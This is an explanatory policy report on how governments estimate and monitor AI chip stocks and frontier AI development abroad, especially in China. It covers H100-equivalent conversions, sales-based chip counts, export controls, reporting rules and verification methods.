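# Monitoring AI chip stocks and frontier AI development in other countries

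## What is monitored, and in what units

Monitoring means gathering and assessing information about AI chips or AI development that a government does not control. It differs from regulation, which consists of binding rules for people, companies and goods within a government's legal reach. A government that monitors another country's AI wants to know:

- how many AI chips the country's organizations hold
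- where the chips are
- who uses them
- which AI models they train and run
- how close those models come to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models that exist at the time.

An answer to one of these questions can mislead about another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that produces most public numbers on AI chips.) An observer who knew only where the chips were and who owned them would have ranked both companies low among AI developers. The same problem arises when companies rent chips in a third country.

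### What AI chips do

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the best known. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Huawei designs the Ascend series in China. An AI chip does the same simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on many numbers at once, while an ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time. This arithmetic makes up nearly all the work in a modern AI model.

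A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, computers repeatedly feed the model text, images or other data, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the parameters without changing them. "Compute" means both the capacity of chips to calculate and the calculations used for a task. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but a company with a billion users has to produce many answers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training.

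No single chip could complete the largest training runs in a practical amount of time. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, of September 2026, as having the highest estimated training computation, at about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak rate of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. One H100 running continuously at that rate would need about 15,000 years to do that many calculations. A hundred thousand H100s would need 55 days, and longer in practice, because chips seldom reach their peak rate.

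Those hundred thousand chips also have to sit close together, because they exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Operators pack them into cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, and large machines outdoors expel the heat. The result is a conspicuous industrial site. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, will need roughly as much electricity as Seattle and cost about $32 billion to build and equip. A developer can spread one training run over several sites, but this adds points of failure. In 2025 Epoch AI expected single-site training to stay the norm for about two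 years, though without much confidence. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the world's biggest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

### Why count chips

Developers also need data, ideas and skilled people, and a government would like to know about all of them. But data can be copied easily, so two countries can hold the same collection. An idea for better training may be simple enough to pass on to someone in another country in a conversation. People can be counted through publications, visas and job listings, but nobody has a sensible unit for the total, since a dozen researchers at one company may matter more than a thousand elsewhere.

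An AI chip is a physical object in one place at a time, and someone has to make it, pay for it, ship it and power it. Nvidia's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation for $100 billion. Epoch AI calculates that this comes to about $25,000 each. At that price, 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion. The chips draw 70 megawatts at full load, and about twice that with servers, networking and cooling included. Spending and electricity use on that scale are hard to keep out of every record.

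Chips leave more evidence than any other input to AI development, and there are few good alternatives to monitoring them. One could watch training runs directly, for example, but about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models. Chips are not necessarily the most important input, since a developer with better ideas gets more out of the same hardware.

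It also helps that so few firms make the chips. The stages run roughly as follows.

1. A designer such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei draws up the chip. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, and companies like Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, from a think tank on AI policy.
2. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates it, mostly in Taiwan. Nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from this one company.
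3. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that is the most expensive component of an AI chip.
4. TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a finished package.

ASML, a Dutch company that supplies TSMC and the memory makers, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features onto silicon. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ASML's machines as the main chokepoints besides TSMC, and HBM as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

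At each chokepoint, one company's records cover a large part of world output. Observers can estimate the number of chips from sales revenue and check that estimate against memory or packaging volumes. Huawei is the large exception. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, so it builds Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and these made up roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI can start its Nvidia estimates from the revenue Nvidia reports every quarter, but for Huawei it has to combine outside analysts' estimates. Huawei's chips are therefore among the hardest to count, even though they matter most to a government watching China, and their share of world production would grow if China succeeded in replacing foreign chips with its own.

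### The H100-equivalent

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, published in January 2026, add up to about 2.25 million AI chips sold by the large designers in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million a year later, a rise of 20%. The combined computing power of the chips sold nearly tripled over the same year, mainly because Nvidia's customers had moved from the H100 and H200 to the newer Blackwell generation, whose chips are about two and a half times as fast.

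The usual remedy is to convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would match it in peak 8-bit operations per second:

**H100e = (number of chips × dense 8-bit operations per second of each chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)**

The total for a mixed fleet is the sum of the results for each type of chip. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. Chips run roughly twice as fast each time the number of bits is halved, so a comparison has to use a single format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit because developers now use it widely for both training and inference. "Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication. Manufacturers often advertise a higher figure that assumes the chip can skip some of them.

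For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, each rated at 1.299 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second. Together they can perform 1.82 × 10^21 operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 gives about 920,000 H100e, so each Trainium2 counts as roughly two thirds of an H100.

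The ratios for other common chips vary by more than a factor of ten. Those below follow from Epoch AI's estimates, except for the Trainium2 ratio, which was calculated above, and the Huawei ratios, which use the specifications in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

| Chip | H100e per chip | Rated maximum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for the Chinese market) | 0.15 | 400 |
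| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.28 to 0.40 | 400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 to 0.81 | 700 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 700 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 960 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 1,200 |

A reported sale of a million chips to China could therefore amount to 150,000 H100e if they were H20s or 2.5 million if they were B200s. The power column also matters because a B200 does nearly twice as much work per watt as an Ascend 910C. An observer who measures a data center's electricity use still has to find out which chips are inside to estimate its computing capacity.

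The Huawei rows have ranges because published specifications differ. For the 910B, they run from 560 to 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second, depending on the variant, so even an exact count of 100,000 chips would convert to a range of 28,000 to 40,000 H100e. No 8-bit figure has been published for the 910C, so You et al. assume it is about double the 16-bit figure.

H100e also measures speed only as published in a chip's specifications. Two fleets with the same total can suit different tasks, because memory and the links between chips matter as well. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li 2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Still, one published specification per chip is hard to improve on for a total that many people have to compare and check, and more refined measures need information about foreign hardware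 that is often missing.

### Stock, flow and the world total

A country's chip stock is all the working AI chips that its organizations hold at one time. The flow is the number of chips they acquire over a period, usually a year or a quarter. The two are easy to confuse in news reports. The stock affects what a country can train and run today. An export ban restricts the flow, but the country keeps the chips it already has until they wear out.

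Most of the world's stock of AI computing power was sold recently, because sales have grown so fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). If sales grow steadily at that rate, the cumulative total grows at the same rate, so the total was 40% (1/2.5) of today's one year ago and 16% two years ago, which means that chips sold in the past two years make up the other 84%.

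Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its world count, but this introduces little error because the stock is growing so fast. AI chips probably last three to six years, and chips more than three years old hold only about 6% of the computing power ever sold. The error would be larger for a country whose supply had been cut off. Its chips would age with few new ones arriving, so a count that still included retired chips would overstate its stock more each year.

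Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. The number of physical chips sold was coincidentally also about 20 million, because older, weaker chips balanced the newer ones. If chips take about three months to get from sale to operation, perhaps 16 million H100e were running at that point. The other 4 million, roughly one quarter's sales, gives an idea of how much computing power can sit in crates and unfinished buildings while the industry grows this quickly.

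The total has risen a good deal since. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.9 million H100e were sold in the third quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing at the pace that Juniewicz and You measured, the first three quarters of 2026 added some 24 million more, for a cumulative total above 40 million by the end of September. This extrapolation may be somewhat high, since they saw signs of a slowdown, though these were not statistically significant. But individual suppliers now ship quantities consistent with it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in its third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before.

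These totals have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives most of its sales estimates with a 90% interval, a range it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the top of the range is typically about twice the bottom. Estimates of who uses the chips are no more precise, even when the company discloses data. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of that compute still ranged from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, with a median of 1.74 million. The compute of a foreign developer that publishes nothing will usually be harder to estimate.

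Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate includes the chips China makes itself. A tenth of the total at the end of 2025 would be about 2 million H100e.

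## What a government can require and what it can only observe

The United States government can make rules for whoever owns or runs the AI chips inside its borders. It can make almost none for the chips in China, and has to find out about them in other ways. Many chips fall between these two cases, such as those a US firm has sold to a Chinese buyer under a license, or owns and rents to one.

The table shows the extent of US government powers over seven kinds of object. "Yes" means the government has the power or could gain it by passing a law, whether or not it uses that power.

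| Object | Demand reports? | Inspect? | Set conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer in the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A data center in the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chip exported under license | Yes, from the exporter, and from the buyer as a condition of the license | Only if the buyer and its government agree | Yes, before the sale |
| A US firm's cloud service with foreign customers | Yes, from the firm | The firm's US sites and records, but not the customer's | Yes, on the firm |
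| A chip bought through a front company | From the seller only | The seller's records, but not the chip | Yes, but the real user never agreed to them |
| A chip made abroad | Only from makers that depend on US technology | Only if the host government agrees | Only on the same makers |
| A foreign developer's unreleased model | No | No | No |

The United States can only observe a foreign developer's unreleased model. In practice, the same is true of a smuggled chip once it has left the seller, and of a chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese buyer.

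### What follows from the difference

A government can require a company it regulates to answer questions, and can penalize it for refusing or lying. A foreign developer does not have to answer, and may publish its figures, keep quiet or mislead. The government therefore has to check whatever the developer publishes and cannot conclude much from its silence.

A rule also changes behavior directly. When the US government requires a license to export a chip, most exporters stop shipping without one. An estimate of China's chip stock, by contrast, can only influence what the US government does next, such as how many licenses it grants.

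Gaps in rules are easier to find than gaps in observation, because lawyers can read a rule and see what it leaves out. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In June, two members proposed a milder measure that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

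A rule that BIS issued in November requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The legal gap it addresses had lasted 17 years, but anyone could have identified it during that time. A government that has failed to find a foreign data center, however, may not know that it has missed anything, and a legislature can't fix that by amending a law.

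A reporting rule produces few reports if the government declines to enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip exports to most of the world and let companies earn higher caps by meeting security standards and agreeing to strict reporting, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though it was still legally in effect a year later, as Pillsbury (2026) noted.

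### Reporting rules

The most detailed US plan for compulsory reporting dates from September 2024. BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report two kinds of activity:

- any training run of more than 10^26 operations
- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold equals about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rating or about 100,000 at their 16-bit rating, and the draft did not specify which to use. A cluster exactly at the threshold could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 12 days at its peak rate.

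A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any such activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training work, the security around it, who held the model's weights, and how the model had done in tests for dangerous abilities. The company would have had 30 days to answer. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. BIS thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

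The proposal never became a binding rule. It carried out an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final version. The government had already received some of the information through a compulsory survey that BIS sent developers in January 2024.

Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have reached only those under US jurisdiction: US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese developer's office in California would have had to report, but its parent company in Hangzhou would not have. BIS would have had to estimate the parent's cluster from outside, and would have had no comparable way to learn the parent's plans for the next six months.

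The European Union has a notification duty in force. Under Article 52 of its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or of knowing that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

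The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer that offers a large model to European customers must therefore notify the Commission, even though the EU has no authority over its data centers. Any government with an attractive market could adopt a similar rule. But a developer that keeps its model for use at home has no obligations to the Commission, and such models may be the ones a foreign government most wants to know about.

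### Export controls on AI models

The US government can act quickly against a company under its jurisdiction. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably tell its users' nationality, within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

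The government was concerned that someone had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. On June 26 the Commerce Department let some trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and it withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

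The order's legal basis was uncertain. As Mayer Brown points out, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and its letter contradicted the three opinions on remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. But other developers had seen that the government was willing to issue such an order. On the day the government partly relaxed it, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had to wait for government approval in July to release them broadly.

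An executive order of June 2 expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the government created a licensing system anyway. He returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), written for the legal site Lawfare.

None of this affected developers in China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework that followed from the June 2 order depends on developers' cooperation and leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," two advanced Chinese models. If Kimi K3 had the hacking abilities that alarmed the government in Fable 5, the United States could test the model and prepare its defenses,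 but it could not order the developer to switch the model off. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, even its developer cannot recall it.

### Following goods abroad

Exports are a mixed case. A foreign buyer has no general duty to the US government, but it wants something the government can withhold, so it may agree to conditions.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the applicant must show that the computing power of its exports will not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must also describe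 how the buyer screens its own customers to prevent military users from getting remote access, and list any remote users the buyer intends to serve in China and certain other countries.

Satellite images can't provide a list of customers, but such a list only states intentions, which the buyer may abandon or may never have had. To test it, the seller's government can carry out end-use checks, in which officials confirm that a buyer is genuine and uses the goods as promised. The US State Department has long done this for arms exports through its Blue Lantern program, with checks before it grants a license, before shipment and after delivery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar approach for AI hardware.

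US officials cannot enter a building in another country without permission. If a buyer refuses to let them in, they can deny it further chips, but this works only as long as the buyer still wants them. If Chinese companies came to rely on Huawei's chips, the United States would lose some of its ability to get answers about the Nvidia chips already in China. A front company has even less reason to cooperate, because it exists to pass the chips on. The government can pursue the seller for ignoring warning signs, but it may not learn that the chips have moved until long afterwards, if at all.

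The US also claims authority over some transactions in which neither the buyer nor the seller is American. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs the same license for advanced chips wherever it operates (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The November rule added license requirements for five whole countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), citing the risk of diversion. It exempts sales to qualifying US-headquartered companies there if the exporter reports them.

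Chips made abroad can fall under US law because chip factories use American technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that when BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on its list of restricted companies, it required factories in other countries to get a license before sending them chips. TSMC has strong reasons to comply because it needs American equipment and customers. A Chinese factory that already makes Ascend chips for Huawei has much less reason to comply, and the United States has to estimate its output from outside.

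### How much consent each method needs

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods into three classes by whose cooperation each one needs. They had in mind a future treaty under which countries would limit AI training or data centers and check on one another. The classes are just as useful without a treaty, because they show which methods a government can still use.

| Class | Methods | Whose consent | Possible evasion |
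|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records, financial records | Nobody's in the observed country | Underground sites, heat released into water, shell companies, domestic chips |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | The observed country's | Hidden chips or code, falsified logs |
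| Hardware-dependent | Chips that report their location or forbidden uses | Chip makers' and their governments' | Altered chips or firmware, false locations |

In arms control, "national technical means" usually refers to a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Wasil and colleagues also include customs and financial records. A government can use all of these without the observed country's consent, but it may need someone else's. The United States can read its own customs records and order its own banks to report suspicious payments. It may need Malaysia's help to follow a shipment from Malaysia to China, and it may have to use espionage to get electricity data from inside China.

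Inspections would reveal much that images cannot, such as which chips a building contains and what they have been running. The United States and Russia accepted similar intrusion under the New START treaty, which allowed them 18 on-site inspections a year to count each other's nuclear weapons. Each side accepted inspectors because it could send its own. No treaty gives the United States comparable access to Chinese data centers, so for now it can inspect only where a buyer and its government agree.

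The United States could introduce some hardware-dependent methods on its own, although Wasil and colleagues say these methods would require an international agreement that includes the major chip makers. Nvidia is an American company, so the United States could require it to build location reporting into every chip it exports, without asking the buyer's government. The Chip Security Act takes roughly this approach. The method would not cover Huawei's chips, and it would be hard to apply to the millions of Nvidia chips already in use.

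Wasil and colleagues drew their list of methods from published literature and interviews with experts, and nobody has tried most of the methods against a state determined to cheat. They doubt that national technical means would catch software violations or a concerted effort at concealment. This seriously limits anyone monitoring China today, because national technical means are the only methods that do not depend on somebody else's agreement.

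### Open and closed countries

Observation is much easier when the other country publishes a lot. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies listed in the United States have to file financial reports every quarter, and a large American data center usually needs a public air-quality permit for its backup generators. An analyst in Beijing can therefore learn a good deal about American compute from public records. Most of this information is public because of securities and pollution laws that have nothing to do with AI.

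Reporting rules for AI would not necessarily give foreign governments more information. BIS intended to keep the reports it proposed in 2024 confidential, so only the US government would have seen them.

An analyst in Washington has less public information to work with. Huawei is not listed on any stock exchange and does not publish its sales of Ascend chips. Many Chinese permits and company records are closed to outsiders, or open only for as long as the authorities allow. But China's state-owned telecom companies publish tenders for servers, and several Chinese AI developers release model weights and technical papers, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not do for their best models. American analysts may therefore know more about a Chinese model than about the data center where it was trained, while the opposite may be true for Chinese analysts studying American AI.

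Most governments have neither spy satellites nor a large intelligence service, so they rely on open data, commercial images and allies. Commercial images can be very good. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used them to find new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. But a country that relies on others for images can be cut off. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government program.

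Smaller states sometimes have legal powers that the United States lacks, because a relevant company or building is on their territory. Taiwan can demand records from TSMC, and the Netherlands decides which of ASML's machines may leave the country. Malaysia can send inspectors into a data center in Johor that the United States can only photograph or ask about. An ally with such powers may be able to establish facts by inspection that a much larger intelligence service could only estimate.

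## Counting chips from sales and production records

An analyst with no inspectors and no satellites can still start from company accounts. Anyone who knows roughly what Nvidia's chips cost can work out from its quarterly revenue how many it sold. The count takes six steps:

1. Find the designer's revenue from AI chips for the quarter.
2. Divide it among the chip models on sale.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.
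4. Convert the chips to H100e.
5. Add up the quarters.
6. Subtract the chips that no longer work.

### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

From February to April 2025, Nvidia sold three kinds of AI chip at very different prices. Epoch AI starts from the "compute" part of Nvidia's data center revenue, which leaves out most networking equipment. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about 13% of compute revenue, so the total was about $35 billion. Nvidia said Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of compute revenue, which leaves about 17% for the Hopper-generation H100 and H200.

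The prices come from press reports and analysts, because Nvidia does not publish a price list. The table uses the middle of Epoch AI's range for each chip.

| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | $24.5 billion | $37,200 | 659,000 | 1,650,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $25,600 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 61,000 |
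| Total | $35 billion | | 1.29 million | 1.94 million |

The H20s were almost a third of the chips and 3% of the computing power.

Epoch AI thinks the average B200 cost between $33,000 and $42,000. At the low price, Nvidia would have sold 742,000 in the quarter, raising the total to 2.15 million H100e; at the high price, it would have sold 583,000, lowering the total to 1.75 million. Uncertainty about the B200's price therefore changes the total by about 10% in either direction.

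An error in the model mix can raise the chip count while lowering total computing power. If Blackwell's share was really 60% and Hopper chips made up the difference, $3.5 billion went on 137,000 more Hoppers and 94,000 fewer B200s. Computing power would be about 100,000 H100e lower, or 5%, because a dollar buys more computing power when spent on B200s. The mix matters most for China. An analyst who saw $4.6 billion of sales to Chinese customers and assumed they were buying H100s would get 180,000 H100e, three times the correct figure.

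Software and cloud services make up 1% to 5% of Nvidia's compute revenue. Some of the rest pays for complete servers, so Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for them. Nvidia's quarters end a month later than calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads the sales evenly over time to line them up with other companies' figures.

### Checking the method

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipments of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, the model's total is 10.7 million H100e and Huang's is 11.5 million, so the model was about 7% low, which is good for an outside estimate. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells rather than 3 million because Nvidia had started counting the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate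 GPUs. A reader who missed the small print would have doubled the Blackwell count.

The method works less well for a company that designs chips for its own use, since there are no sales to outsiders. Google pays Broadcom to produce its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI's median price for the TPU v7 is $12,000, but one research firm put the price at $8,000. At that lower price, the same spending buys 50% more chips.

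Amazon's Trainium2 chips were even harder to count. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million, based largely on the size of the data centers Amazon was building for Anthropic. That was 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed a month later. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year, which fits Amazon's figure well.

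An analyst can thus use production records to find errors in an estimate made another way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives data on how much advanced silicon, memory and packaging the leading designers use. A designer uses the memory months before it sells the chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* therefore assigns components to the quarter of use, and an analyst has to shift the figures to later quarters before comparing them with sales.

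### Subtracting old chips

Retired chips could change the total for China a good deal. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese buyers had legally acquired about 460,000 H100e of foreign chips by early 2026. Nearly half of that came from A100s, A800s and H800s, which the United States had banned from sale to China by October 2023.

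If AI chips last three years, about 245,000 of the 460,000 H100e will still be working at the end of 2026. If they last six years, almost all of the 460,000 will. Nobody outside China knows which lifespan is closer to the truth. Owners who can't easily buy replacements have good reason to keep repairing old chips that an American company would throw out.

### Assigning chips to owners

Nvidia does not publish a list of its customers and their purchases, but it does say what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, which has been around half. Financial analysts estimate how that half is divided among the companies. For 2024, they attributed about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google.

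Epoch AI compares these shares with what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending. That seemed unlikely for a company building AI data centers, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also adds 3% to 6% to the chip counts of the biggest buyers, because they pay less per chip.

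A few owners disclose enough for a better estimate. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, reported adding 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity during 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the server and other equipment. In 2025 it published only its power capacity, so Epoch AI used similar ratios for newer chips to calculate the number of chips, and estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

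China's chips are easier to count in one respect, because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese customers. Epoch AI therefore assigns all of them to China, along with all of Huawei's Ascends. The table gives approximate totals for the end of 2025. The hyperscalers' total is their 71% share, as found by Epoch AI, multiplied by a world stock of 20 million H100e. The last row is the remainder.

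| Owner | H100e |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (the hyperscalers) | 14.2 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 million |
| All other owners | 3.3 million |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5%, less than that of any of the four biggest hyperscalers. Nvidia supplied about 400,000 H100e of China's identified compute. Huawei, which publishes no sales figures, supplied about 710,000 H100e, almost two thirds of the total.

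Epoch AI lacks the information to divide the 3.3 million H100e in the last row by owner, but most of them are probably not hidden. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own the majority. Others belong to national AI projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore, and Tesla reported having 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

The remainder still matters for China, because most smuggled chips seem to pass through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, which fall into this group. If a tenth of the remainder had gone to China, the Chinese total would be 30% higher. Errors in other parts of the count also affect the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly, which had inflated the "other" category by about 1 million H100e, nearly as much as the entire count for China.

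The estimate from customs records, that about 10% of AI compute ended up in China, tracks chips by country rather than by owner. Smuggling may explain much of the gap between this estimate and the ownership count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled to China through 2025, and adding those to the ownership count raises China's share to about 9%.

### Estimating chips made in China

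Some Chinese designers publish accounts. Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips for use outside data centers, an estimate based on revenue from that business. That leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. At 0.26 H100e each, they total about 29,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk counts nine Chinese chip designers besides Huawei and attributes 204,000 H100e to them in total, compared with 700,000 to Huawei. It took the Huawei figure from Epoch AI's data, so the agreement between the two sources doesn't confirm the figure.

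Analysts disagree about Huawei's output. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. SemiAnalysis's total is 15% higher in chips but over 40% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e), because it includes a larger share of 910Cs, which are more than twice as powerful as 910Bs. Epoch AI gives more weight to SemiAnalysis, which published more detail, and estimates 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

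The US Commerce Department gave a far lower figure of 200,000 Ascend chips. Epoch AI suggests this figure may include only chips made entirely in China, which would have left out many Ascend chips in 2025.

#### Wafers and dies

A factory prints many copies of a chip's circuit on a round silicon wafer and cuts them apart into pieces called dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. The number of chips that a supply of wafers can support is:

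**chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip**

The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer. At a 50% yield, a wafer gives 40 working dies, enough for 20 chips. At 40% it gives 16 chips, and at 60% it gives 24.

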